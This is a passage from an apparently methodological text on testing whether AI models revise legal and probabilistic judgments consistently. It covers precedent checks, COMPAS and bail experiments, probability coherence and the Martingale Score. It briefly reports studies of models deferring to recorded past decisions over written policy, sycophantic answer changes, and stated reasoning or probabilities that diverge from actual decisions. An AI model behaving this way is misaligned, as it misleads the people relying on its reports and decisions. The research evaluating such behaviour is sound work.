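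Even following an old reason can have this effect if the court has a choice. Suppose a court hears a case with p1, p2, d1 and d2, is free to decide either way, and finds for the plaintiff because of p1. The plaintiff must now win a case with p1, d1 and d2, which was open before. Paulino-Passos and Toni argue that such changes don't violate cautious monotonicity, because they settle an open question and never reverse an outcome the precedents required.

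An evaluator can check this by adding a decision whose outcome and reason the case base already required, then asking again about other cases with forced outcomes. None of those answers should change. But the evaluator needs to confirm that the added decision has no new authority. If the Court of Appeal reaches the same result as an earlier County Court, for the same reason, the factors add nothing new, but the High Court now has a precedent it must follow.

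## Testing AI decisions against earlier cases

The precedent in an a fortiori check can also be a system's own answer about a slightly different set of facts.

### Bail and a worse criminal record

Fluri and colleagues tested bail decisions this way. They used data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had gathered to investigate COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each of 1,560 suspects should get bail. The prompt gave the suspect's sex and age, the charge, and the number of previous convictions and juvenile charges.

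The researchers then wrote ten altered records for each suspect, five milder and five worse. To make a record worse, they changed one or two items, for example by replacing a misdemeanour with a felony or adding a previous crime. The answer should never become more favourable when the record is made worse, or less favourable when it is made milder.

The model broke this rule for 78 suspects, or 5%. The paper's main text describes all 78 as cases where the model stopped denying bail when the suspect's record got worse. The appendix more broadly counts any move in the wrong direction, including a move to "undecided". Only three suspects went from denial to release with a worse record, and seven went from release to denial with a milder one. The other 68 cases therefore involved an undecided answer, although the prompt had told the model to answer only yes or no. When the researchers used a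 setting that makes the model's answers more random, they found 21 violations, two of them complete reversals.

The 5% is a share of suspects, and the model had several chances to fail on each one. If its first answer was a denial, any of the five worse records could reveal a violation, so the rate per comparison is probably lower.

In the P and Q form, P means that the second record is at least as bad as the first on every item and otherwise identical. Q means that the second answer is no more favourable than the first. The check is sound if an added offence can only count against release, whatever else is in the record. The evaluator then doesn't need to know how bad a record must be to justify denying bail, because any record that justifies it still does so after another offence is added. The evaluator also doesn't need to weigh a felony against three petty thefts, because no altered record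 gets worse in one respect and better in another.

Fluri and colleagues chose the bail question with this in mind. Earlier researchers had asked whether the person would reoffend within two years, but it is conceivable, though unlikely, that beyond some number of crimes, one more makes reoffending less likely. Fluri and colleagues thought that granting bail because of an extra crime would be plainly unfair and illogical.

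The assumption could still fail because of the purpose of bail. Judges in New York, for example, have long had to base bail on the risk that a defendant will not return to court, rather than on how dangerous the defendant seems. A past offence then matters only as evidence about attendance, and it could count in the defendant's favour. Someone who came to every hearing in three earlier cases may be more likely to return than someone with no history. The prompt did not mention attendance, so this doesn't excuse the 78 violations, but an evaluator who adds fuller court histories would have to reconsider the assumed direction.

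The word "bail" causes another problem, because courts have a milder option, which is release without bail. New York courts now have to release most people charged with misdemeanours without requiring money bail. A model could correctly answer "no" to bail for a misdemeanour, because the person should be released without it, and "yes" for a felony, but the check would report an error. Asking "Should the court detain this person until trial?" avoids this problem.

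By contrast, a law that stops judges from considering juvenile charges would not break the check, since Q allows the two answers to be equal.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes the same kind of rule for people who want to contest an automated decision.

### Treating a dataset as a case base

A dataset can supply the precedents instead. Van Woerkom applied the result model to several datasets, treating each row as a decided case, the columns as dimensions and the label as the outcome.

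The model needs a direction for every feature. An expert can choose it, or a program can infer it from the data. Van Woerkom compared two statistical methods for inferring it. One measures each feature's correlation with the outcome separately, and the other, logistic regression, estimates the influence of all the features together.

Correlation can rank rare categories badly. Asian defendants made up 0.4% of the original COMPAS data and had the lowest reoffending rate, at 28%. The rate for white defendants, who made up 34% of the data, was 40%. Correlation still ranked white defendants as the least likely to reoffend, because a category with very few members can only produce a correlation close to zero.

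Once the directions are set, a case is inconsistent if another case forces the opposite outcome for it. Suppose a 40-year-old with three previous offences has the label "high risk" and a 35-year-old with five has the label "low risk". The younger person has the stronger case for "high risk", so each decision contradicts the other and both count as inconsistent. The score for a dataset is:

Consistency = 100% × (1 − inconsistent cases ÷ all cases)

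The table gives some of the results. Where there are two figures, the first uses correlation and the second logistic regression.

| Dataset | What the outcome records | Cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether the person reoffended within two years | 5,873 | 8.1% |
| COMPAS, relabelled | A simple rule's prediction from age and previous offences | 907 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | Whether someone has a duty to repair damage | 1,024 | 98.6% |
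| Fictional welfare benefit | Whether a pensioner qualifies | 99,988 | 71.1% or 48.5% |
| Welfare benefit, simplified | The same, using only features with a fixed direction | 96,348 | 100% |
| Fictional telephone company | Whether a customer left | 7,010 | 59.2% or 95.6% |

The COMPAS score is low because the labels record what people did, and nobody's behaviour sets a precedent for anyone else's. A few unusual cases account for most of the conflict. One was a 23-year-old man with a felony charge and 11 previous offences who did not reoffend. If he is a precedent, 4,036 people in the data should not have reoffended either, but 1,765 of them did. Another was a 49-year-old woman with a misdemeanour charge and no previous offences who did reoffend. If she is a precedent, about 5,000 people should have reoffended too.

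Van Woerkom then reduced the data to age and previous offences and replaced the labels with the predictions of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. The inconsistency disappeared because the rule applies the same standard to everyone and always treats youth and previous offences as signs of higher risk.

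The welfare data also came from a consistent rule, but greater distance to the hospital helps some claims and hurts others. The benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be less than, say, 50 miles away if the spouse is an inpatient, and at least that far if the spouse is an outpatient. In a version of the data with only four features, a single refused claim forced the refusal of every claim that the rule would grant. Removing distance, type of patient and sex, and adjusting the rule to match, raised consistency to 100%.

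The theory therefore suits data in which someone judged each case by a stable standard, each feature always counts the same way, and no important feature is missing.

Using five features, such as age and previous offences, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues found that only 0–14% of the COMPAS program's risk scores were consistent (*A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, 2024). The main problem was missing features, because the program also uses information that ProPublica never received, including a measure of drug problems. A 25-year-old with two previous offences might properly get a lower score than a 30-year-old with one if the older person has a serious drug problem.

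The researchers did have the main inputs to another of the program's outputs, the recommended level of supervision, which depends largely on its risk scores. Consistency for this output was 84% with the raw risk scores and 100% with the same scores converted to a scale from 1 to 10. That improvement should have been impossible, because converting scores to a coarser scale can create ties but should never reverse the order of two people.

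In the ProPublica data, one man's raw score of 0.14 became a 7, while another's lower score of 0.11 became an 8. The researchers could not determine whether the program, the data entry or something else was the cause. They say nobody had noticed the problem before, despite years of research on this dataset.

In the same study, measured consistency depended heavily on how the directions were chosen. On the 1-to-10 scale, supervision levels were 100% consistent with directions chosen by hand but 22% consistent with directions from linear regression. An evaluator who relied on the regression would have reported thousands of false violations.

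### What an inconsistent record does to a check

If a case base is inconsistent, its precedents force both outcomes for some sets of facts. One example is a 30-year-old man with a felony charge, five previous offences, ten days in jail and ten days in custody. He is older than the 23-year-old and has a milder record, so that precedent requires "will not reoffend". He is also younger than the 49-year-old woman and has a worse record, so her case requires "will reoffend". A check that reports every contradiction with a precedent would count either answer as an error.

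Van Woerkom proves that, under the result model, adding cases never removes a forced outcome. A wrongly recorded decision therefore keeps its effect no matter how many correct ones are added.

Canavotto's rule prevents these false alarms by allowing any decision with at least one supporting precedent. It would allow either answer for the 30-year-old, so the check would flag neither. In a record with as many conflicts as the COMPAS data, the rule would leave few cases to test.

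The evaluator should therefore measure consistency before writing any test questions, and then read the few cases that cause most of the conflict. It is reasonable to correct or remove a case if it contains typing errors, if it lacks an important fact, or if a later court has overruled it. The evaluator should not delete cases just to eliminate the conflict, because the choice of which to delete also determines which side the remaining cases favour.

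### Can models find the distinctions that matter?

A model that departs from a precedent should be able to identify a difference that justifies doing so. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues tested this in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2026), using artificial trade-secret disputes built from CATO's factors. Each problem had a precedent and a new case, with four factors in each, and a program calculated the right answers. The three tasks had 253 problems each.

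1. List every difference that could make the precedent a poor guide to the new case.
2. Decide whether one side could emphasise a given difference and whether the other could play it down.
3. List all the significant differences, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot play down.

The second and third tasks require CATO's hierarchy. Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent took security measures and the new plaintiff did not. The defendant can emphasise this difference if nothing else in the new case shows an effort to keep the information secret. But if the new defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, the plaintiff can downplay it, because the agreement also shows such an effort. A strong factor for the other side can block weak links in the hierarchy.

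All six models scored 100% on the first task. The five reasoning models scored between 64.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92.1% (GPT-5) on the second task, and between 11.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 34.0% (Qwen3-235B) on the third. The sixth model, a version of Qwen3 that does not reason before answering, scored 30.0% on the second task and zero on the third.

In the third task, one missing or extra factor made the whole answer wrong, so a model that usually judges a single difference correctly could still score poorly. In one mistake the researchers examined, GPT-OSS 120B treated a minor difference as significant because it overlooked a second factor that supported the same legal issue by another route.

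Longer reasoning was not a sign of a better answer. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Harder problems may explain some of that gap.

These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. But the pattern matters for test design because a model can list every difference between two cases without identifying which ones would justify a different result. An evaluator should therefore ask for the differences and for which ones matter to the result.

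### Can models tell that a precedent has been overruled?

A reversal can also be right because the precedent no longer binds anyone. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 examples of a US Supreme Court majority explicitly overruling earlier decisions. They gave five models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case it overruled, whether it overruled a given case, and whether the earlier case overruled the later one, which is impossible.

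| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.9% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

The last column is not good evidence of legal understanding, because the right answer was always "false" and a model could find it by comparing the dates. Qwen3-235B did very well on that column but almost never confirmed a real overruling.

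Gemini 2.5 Pro's results contain an inconsistency that can be detected without an answer key. It named the overruled cases correctly in 173 examples but confirmed the overruling in only 100. In at least 73 examples, then, it named the right case when asked an open question but did not answer "true" when asked directly about the overruling. It answered "unknown" to the direct question 131 times. GPT-5 did so only three times, but wrongly answered "false" 55 times.

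Older decisions were harder. GPT-5 named the overruled cases in 82.5% of examples from 1954 onwards and 35.3% of examples from before 1882, though there were only 17 examples from the earlier period.

Most later decisions that weaken a precedent don't overrule it. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models could classify 239 citations by how the later court treated the earlier case. With five broad categories, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 79.1% of the time. But a model that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 70% of the precedents that were no longer valid. With 16 finer categories, the best score was 67.7%, from GPT-5-mini.

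Commercial services that track the status of precedents make mistakes too. The dataset includes ten citations that such services wrongly marked as negative. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes the automatic detection of overturned cases as an unsolved research problem, which is partly why its search tool is built around lawyers' earlier briefs. An evaluator should therefore have a lawyer confirm the status of every precedent in a test.

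### How current models use recorded decisions

A model can also agree with a precedent by copying its recorded outcome instead of reasoning from it. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this on requests for refunds, repairs and similar benefits under nine companies' and agencies' policies. They chose 65 close calls and paired each with three past requests that were almost identical but clearly stronger or weaker. Then they changed only the recorded decisions for the past requests.

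The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request. With no past requests, it approved 51.5%.

| Past requests | Recorded as approved | No decision recorded | Recorded as denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the new one | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Weaker than the new one | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

If these past decisions were binding precedents, two of the six combinations would determine the answer. If a weaker request had been approved, the new one would have to be approved, and if a stronger request had been denied, the new one would have to be denied. The model moved in the right direction in both cases. But the denial of a weaker request also reduced approvals, from 58.5% to 32.1%, and the a fortiori constraint cannot explain that drop because such a denial would not determine the answer. The past decisions also had no authority here, since the model was instructed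 to apply the written policy.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. The researchers detected no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The effect of the recorded decisions on DeepSeek fell from 39.0 to 21.8 percentage points when the researchers told it that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria. When a search tool chose the past requests, reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points towards the false records.

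Past requests affected the answers even when they were shown without a decision. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing stronger ones than after seeing weaker ones, with differences of 13 to 41 points. One guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek called this a minor inconvenience when it was also shown requests from guests who had no water at all. The model may have been inferring what the request lacked, or the worse cases may have raised its standard for a refund.

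The size of these effects partly reflects Yao and colleagues' use of close calls, which they selected using DeepSeek's own answers. Even so, an evaluator should show the same precedents with both versions of a question, unless the test is meant to vary the precedent. Including precedents that don't constrain the answer also helps. If these change the answer as much as binding precedents do, the model is probably copying outcomes.

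### How to write a precedent check

1. Fix the date and the court. State when the events happened, which court is deciding and when, and remove any precedent that does not bind that court. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, warns that scoring old judgments against current law measures both how well a model reasons and how far the law has moved. Models will not reliably sort this out themselves. In the Chinese cases that Huang and colleagues studied, 69–94% of each model's errors came from applying the new code where the old law governed, and more reasoning rarely helped.

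2. List the factors and the side each one favours. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, give a convenient model, a table of all 26 CATO factors with a one-line meaning and a side for each. Definitions have to separate similar facts. One factor applies if competitors *could* reverse-engineer the information, and another if the defendant actually did. Adding the second also adds the first, so a question that seems to change one factor may change two.

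3. Have lawyers confirm the directions. Ask at least two of them, separately, whether each factor could ever count the other way, alone or in combination with another. Drop any factor that could, or limit the check to cases where its direction is fixed. Statistics can help find mistakes, but they should not have the final word.

4. Test the precedents for consistency, and resolve or set aside any conflicts.

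5. Generate only pairs in which the precedents force both outcomes. Some pairs should require the same answer twice, and others should require a change. Check the written questions against the factor definitions as well, because a sentence added for realism can bring in an extra factor. When Zhang and Ashley had a person audit 220 short passages written and labelled by language models, the person agreed with 217 of the labels.

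6. Send all other pairs to human review, without counting either answer as an error.

Take the trade-secret precedent that the plaintiff won with deception and security measures against disclosure. Add a second binding precedent, which the defendant won because competitors could reverse-engineer the product, although the plaintiff had taken security measures. The result model gives these answers:

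| New case | Who must win | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, security measures, disclosure | Plaintiff | Starting point |
| The same, plus a bribed employee | Plaintiff | The answer must stay the same |
| Security measures, disclosure, reverse engineering possible | Defendant | The answer must change |
| Deception, security measures, disclosure, reverse engineering possible | Either | Human review |

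The second precedent doesn't settle the last case, because the defendant there used deception. The reviewer should see the model's explanation as well as its answer, since a permitted outcome can still rest on a reason the first precedent rules out.

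## Checking answers given as probabilities

Probabilities given before and after an update show how much the AI's confidence in a conclusion changed, while yes-or-no answers show only whether the AI still accepts it. Probability theory also helps because it requires probabilities held at the same time to be consistent with each other but allows new evidence to raise or lower them.

Suppose the buyer of the coat is an adult who claims the signature on the contract is forged. On the current evidence, a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the buyer signed. A handwriting expert is about to examine the signature. The model gives a probability of 0.4 that the expert will express doubts. It also gives a probability of 0.4 that the buyer signed, given that the expert expresses doubts.

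Probabilities that rest on the same information are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. If "the buyer signed" gets 0.7, "the buyer did not sign" must get 0.3. But the drop from 0.7 to 0.4 breaks no rule, because the first figure is P(A), the probability of A on the present information, and the second is P(A given B), the probability of A if B is also true. B can raise the probability of A, lower it or leave it unchanged.

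### Checks that allow for new evidence

In the table, A is "the buyer signed" and B is "the expert expresses doubts". All the checks hold no matter how strongly B counts against A. Most of them are among the ten that Paleka and colleagues used.

| Check | What must hold | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.16 lies between 0.1 and 0.4 |
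| Disjunction | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 0.94 = 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.16 |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B) | 0.16 = 0.4 × 0.4 |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.229 × 0.7 |

A check that P(A given B) is close to P(A) is sound only if B is irrelevant to A, which the evaluator has to establish separately. This check is a numerical version of the general ban on reversals, and it would count the drop to 0.4 as an error.

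The rules limit how far expected news can lower a belief, as with the parcels that fell just below the 0.9 threshold. But if B is no more probable than "not A", learning B can lower the probability of A to zero.

Some checks predict a forecaster's accuracy better than others. Paleka and colleagues compared several models' violations with their forecasting errors. Violations of the conditional check correlated with error at 0.92 on questions from prediction platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. One possible reason is that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

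The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen checks. It became more consistent on those checks, but its consistency on other checks and the accuracy of its forecasts did not reliably improve.

### Testing a whole set of forecasts

An evaluator can also test many related answers together. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them. If someone's probabilities are incoherent and they will bet at those odds, a Dutch book exists against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this idea in *Dutch Books for Language Models* to test 15 models on the next day's share prices, asking each model for the probabilities of 14 related events in separate conversations.

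In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. Moving each of the three answers by about 0.011 would remove the conflict, and 0.011 is also the guaranteed profit per unit staked against the model. This profit therefore measures how much at least one answer has to change to make the set coherent.

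On average, that change was about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

They then added remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the remarks made its answers less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The same remark came with all 14 questions, so the answers should have been consistent with each other even if the user's optimism was weak evidence about the share. The evaluator can therefore detect this error without deciding whether the remark should have changed the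 forecast.

Since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs, chance was not the main cause of the incoherence. The incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked all 14 questions at once. To learn how a model serves users in separate conversations, an evaluator should therefore ask the questions separately.

### The martingale property

Coherence also limits the beliefs a reasoner can expect to hold later. The proof has three steps:

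1. A is true either together with B or without it, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).
2. By the conditional rule, P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B), and P(A and not B) = P(not B) × P(A given not B).
3. Therefore P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B).

Suppose the reasoner will learn whether B is true and will then adopt the matching conditional probability. The right-hand side of step 3 is the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. That average must equal the present belief. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a martingale, so this is the martingale property. It holds for any number of possible pieces of evidence:

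Expected later belief, given a present belief of p = p

In the signature example, the present belief is 0.7. There is a 0.4 probability that it will fall to 0.4, and a 0.6 probability that the expert will express no doubts. If x is the belief in that second case:

0.7 = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × x

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a contract's signature being genuine and a probability of 0.4 to an expert raising doubts about it, and would lower the first figure to 0.4 after hearing those doubts. Because doubts would count against the signature, their absence must count in its favour. For the average later belief to equal the current 0.7, the model's belief if the expert raises no doubts must be (0.7 − 0.4 × 0.4)/0.6 = 0.9. A model that would stay at 0.7 in that case has an average later belief of only 0.58. It ignores the evidence from the absence of doubts, and the evaluator can establish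 this without knowing who signed the contract.

Testing the property this way requires asking a model four questions, one each for P(A), P(B), P(A given B) and P(A given not B). When Paleka and colleagues did this, OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 47% of the sets built from platform questions and 45% of those built from news articles. Potash used the same equation to check the law of total probability, and the best recent models came close to satisfying it.

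In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' probabilities for medical diagnoses were consistent. They withheld one detail about a patient and asked how likely each possible value of it was. They also asked for the probability of disease without the detail and given each value. The probability without the detail should equal the average of the others, weighted by how likely each value is. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout typically missed this average by much more than a simple statistical model trained on patient data did.

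### The Martingale Score

Testing for the martingale property can also reveal a bias in how a model revises its beliefs. If the property holds, you can't predict from a model's current belief alone whether that belief will next rise or fall. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested this while language models reasoned about a question. They were looking for belief entrenchment, their term for a tendency to move further towards the answer the model already favoured.

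Each model wrote out its reasoning in steps. A second model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, acted as a judge and assigned a probability to the answer after each step. The researchers treated the earlier probability as the prior belief and the later one as the posterior, and fitted a straight line to the results from many questions:

posterior − prior = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. Its expected value is zero if the martingale property holds. A positive score means that the higher the prior, the more the belief tends to rise. With a score of 0.1, for example, a belief of 0.8 rises on average 0.05 more in one step than a belief of 0.3.

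The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. They answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and judged from abstracts and reviews whether a conference would accept a paper. Each model either reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself. It was told to think critically, told to argue only for its existing belief, or given no special instructions. Each entry in the last two columns therefore covers 18 settings.

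| Questions | Average score, reasoning alone | Significantly positive, reasoning alone | Significantly positive, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Opinions | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper reviews | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 settings. Instructions to think critically barely changed the average, which was 0.072 with them and 0.075 with no instructions. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others. Most leading models are now trained this way, so the scores may overstate the problem in current systems.

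The researchers conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. This fits the forecasts, but in the paper reviews the score was higher with debate in 13 of 18 settings.

After reading each step, the judge had to give its own probability as an independent observer. The score therefore reflects how the written reasoning would change a reader's probability, which may differ from the probability the model would have given. Two people who rated about 20 problems mostly agreed with the judge, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72, so its ratings were not arbitrary.

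Forecasts were less accurate in settings with more entrenchment. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Among models reasoning alone, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one worse than 0.25. They did not find this link for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are unreliable. The link in forecasting is a correlation between settings, so poor reasoning could be causing both the entrenchment and the errors.

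### Why the score cannot condemn one reversal

A coherent reasoner who starts at 0.7 in the signature example will fall to 0.4 in about 40 of every 100 similar cases and rise to 0.9 in the other 60. A model that fell to 0.4 in all 100 would clearly be biased, but at least some of those falls would probably be right, and the count alone doesn't show which ones.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the squared change in a belief p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

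| Expert's report | Probability | New belief | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.21 − 0.24 = −0.03 |
| No doubts | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The averages match, but neither individual report satisfies the equation. After hearing doubts, the reasoner has changed its probability a lot and become less certain, which is the right response to that report. A model that keeps making large changes without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, but it takes many updates to establish this.

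An evaluator can check a single update if the question supplies all the necessary probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein classes and fixed the probability of each experimental result for each class, so that they could calculate the right belief after every experiment. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first, but modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. An evaluator can therefore reasonably expect a current model to update correctly when it has the necessary probabilities. In a dispute about a signature, however, the evaluator cannot calculate the right answer this way, because nobody supplies the probability that an expert would doubt a genuine signature.

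### How the choice of questions can look like bias

The martingale property concerns what a reasoner expects, but an evaluator sees only what happened on the chosen questions. Suppose a coherent forecaster gives ten events a probability of 0.7 and ten others 0.3. The evaluator has picked questions with unsurprising outcomes, so nine of the first ten events happen and only one of the second ten. When the forecaster learns the outcomes, its average belief rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first group and falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the second. The Martingale Score is 1, which looks like extreme entrenchment, even though every update was correct.

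If all 20 events had happened, the low beliefs would have risen more than the high ones, and the score would have been −1. This can easily happen with questions written from news reports, because the answer is usually yes. Paleka and colleagues tried to correct for it by changing names and other details in their questions.

This problem is less serious in He and colleagues' study, because the models were reasoning about information they already had. In tests that supply new evidence, the evaluator should choose the questions before knowing the outcomes, and should include the cases where the expected evidence never arrived.

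### Whether stated probabilities guide decisions

A model can also state coherent probabilities that have little to do with its decisions. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability had captured all the model's information about the patient, the diagnosis would not have helped predict who was ill. But the diagnosis added some information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Using it alongside the probability reduced prediction error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

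The gap seems to be smaller in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 judgments and decisions about each case, on subjects such as screening for kidney disease, and used the answers to infer a single underlying degree of belief. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers together did. It predicted weaker models' answers much less well.

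The same model can give different probabilities for the same case on different runs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. An evaluator should therefore ask each question several times and average the answers before testing whether the averages are consistent with each other.

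A model's stated probabilities may not reflect everything it has learned. In the early rounds of the strategic games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the model's internal belief updates were much closer to Bayes' rule than the updates it stated.

### Standards of proof as thresholds

Courts have to reach verdicts on uncertain facts. In an English civil case, a disputed fact counts as proved if it is more likely than not, which we can represent as a probability above 0.5. A criminal court has to be sure of guilt, a much higher standard that judges don't express as a number.

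With a threshold of 0.5, weak evidence that lowers the probability that a signature is genuine from 0.52 to 0.48 should change the verdict from "must pay" to "need not pay". Stronger evidence that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 should leave the verdict unchanged. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the size of the update and how close the original probability was to the threshold to judge whether the verdict should change.

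Fluri and colleagues found such flips in a classifier that predicted human rights violations. When they reworded a randomly chosen fact in each case, the verdict changed only where the original probability had been near 50%. The rewording added no information, so the probabilities should not have shifted at all, but the shifts were small and the changed verdicts made them look larger. When the researchers reworded the fact the classifier weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped, so not every reversal can be dismissed as a small shift near the threshold.

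A model may also use a different threshold from the one in its instructions. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent decisions as a required probability, as penalties for each kind of mistake, and as a bet. Of the three models they showed as examples, GPT-5.6 Terra stayed closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often used a higher threshold when the decision was presented as a bet.

The evaluator must also specify what the threshold applies to. Suppose the shop has to prove that the buyer signed and that it delivered the coat. If these facts are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, each is more likely than not, but the probability of both is 0.49. The shop wins if the court applies the threshold to each fact separately and loses if the court applies it to the whole claim.

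Verdicts don't satisfy the martingale property even when the probabilities behind them do. At a probability of 0.7, the verdict on the signature is "genuine". The expert's report has a 0.4 probability of reversing that verdict and can't make it more favourable. If "genuine" counts as 1 and "not proved" as 0, the present verdict is 1 and the expected later verdict is 0.6. A Martingale Score calculated from verdicts would therefore show drift even for a coherent reasoner. The evaluator should ask for both the probability and the verdict, test the probabilities for coherence and drift, and check the verdict only against the stated threshold.

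## Judging whether a particular reversal was justified

Many of the checks so far end by sending a reversal to a reviewer, who has to decide whether the update justified the change, given what the model could have known when it answered. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defends this standard because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can happen to be true. For example, a model reasons well if it gives up a correct answer because a normally reliable textbook contains a misprint. Switching to the correct answer because of a user's lucky guess is still poor reasoning.

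### A review in six steps

1. Repeat both questions. Ask each version at least ten times in fresh conversations, because a single pair of answers may differ by chance. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, flagged pairs of questions on which models contradicted themselves, then collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of the flagged pairs still met their criteria. If the reversal happened within one conversation, repeat it in that form too, since a model may behave differently when it can see its earlier answer.

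2. Isolate the update. List every difference between the two versions, including tone and order, and write a version that changes only the fact under review. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated a mistake by Gemma 3 27B, which said that a piece of code produced numbers from 2 to 9 when it produced numbers from 2 to 11. The code's two inputs had the names "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" cut the mistake from 26 answers in 30 to 1 in 30.

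3. Ask what the update attacks. It may undermine a premise, undercut the inference or rebut the conclusion. Write down what the answer should now be, which may be "undecided". If it does none of these things, it cannot justify a reversal.

4. Remove the update and see whether the old answer returns. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a model's behaviour if it moved the rate of that behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved the rate by 15 or less. A reviewer can borrow those limits and treat anything in between as unclear.

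5. Apply the same reason to a mirrored case. Keep the reason the model gave, but swap the parties or change a detail that the reason makes irrelevant.

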